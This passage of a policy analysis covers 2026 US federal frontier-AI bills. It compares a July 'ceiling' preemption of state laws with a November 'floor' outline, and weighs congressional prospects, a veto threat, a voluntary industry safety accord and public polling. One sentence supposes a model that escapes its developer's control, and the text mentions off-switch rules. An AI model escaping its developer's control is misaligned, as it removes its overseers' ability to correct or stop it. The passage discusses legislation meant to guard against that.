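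The July bill was narrower but had no time limit. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could ask to receive developers' reports, and could sue companies that broke the federal law.

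The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause. But the word "new" could lead to a lawsuit, because California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new.

On 19 November Trahan instead outlined a floor, which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and displace weaker ones. She had not published a revised bill by 26 November. The table compares how the two versions would probably treat some possible state rules.

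| State rule | July bill (ceiling) | November outline (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident within 15 days | Displaced | Displaced, because the federal deadline is 72 hours |
| Report an incident within 24 hours | Displaced | Stays |
| Keep an off-switch | Stays, because it is outside the three areas | Stays |
| Protect children who use chatbots | Stays | Stays |

A federal ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter rules, would spare developers from writing several versions of the same plan. But AI is changing quickly, and Congress might take years to update its rules while states couldn't tighten theirs. With a federal floor, states could respond sooner by adding stricter rules, though the strictest large state could end up setting the rule for the whole country.

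It is easy to exaggerate how much a patchwork of state laws would burden frontier AI developers. Slaughter and May counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures, but state AI laws also cover subjects such as hiring, chatbots and deepfakes, which the July bill would largely leave alone. The three state frontier laws closely resemble one another and the June draft, as IAPP points out, so a company that complies with one has already done much of the work needed to comply with the others.

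Congress could reduce the remaining burden by setting minimum federal standards and requiring states to accept the federal incident report in place of their own. California's law already lets its emergency services office accept a federal reporting standard that is as strict as the state's. Requiring all states to accept the federal report would save companies duplicate paperwork while still letting states ask for more.

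### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats will be able to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but would need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. They will first have to agree among themselves. Lieu says he would reject a federal ceiling. Lau and colleagues write that, according to Politico, Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Without Obernolte, the bill could lose some of the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

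Committee chairs may also compete for control of AI legislation. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but sent H.R. 9917 to Homeland Security. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

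Trump's threatened veto is the larger obstacle. The FRONTIER Act had only 11 cosponsors from both parties in mid-November, far short of the Republican support needed to override him. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the White House's March outline. But the aims he had in mind include protecting children, limiting electricity costs and preventing censorship, and a bill with only those aims would do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

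The September accord is a better starting point. Trump has already endorsed internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, and six of the largest AI companies have promised to provide them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. A short bill that made these promises enforceable and added a 72-hour incident report would be harder for Trump to veto than one that created a licensing agency. Democrats who want a shutdown power might find the bill too weak, but they could pursue that power separately.

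The public favors action, but polls are less clear about what kind. AP-NORC found that most Americans think AI is developing "too fast," but that finding isn't about any particular law. Local complaints about power and land may explain part of the November exit poll result, since voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers.

The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for the AI Kill Switch Act, says 81% of voters in its own pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would say they oppose safety. The AI Policy Institute's poll on off-switches is more useful to Congress because it concerns an actual policy. None of these questions required a choice between audits and official approval, or between letting states exceed federal rules and forbidding it.
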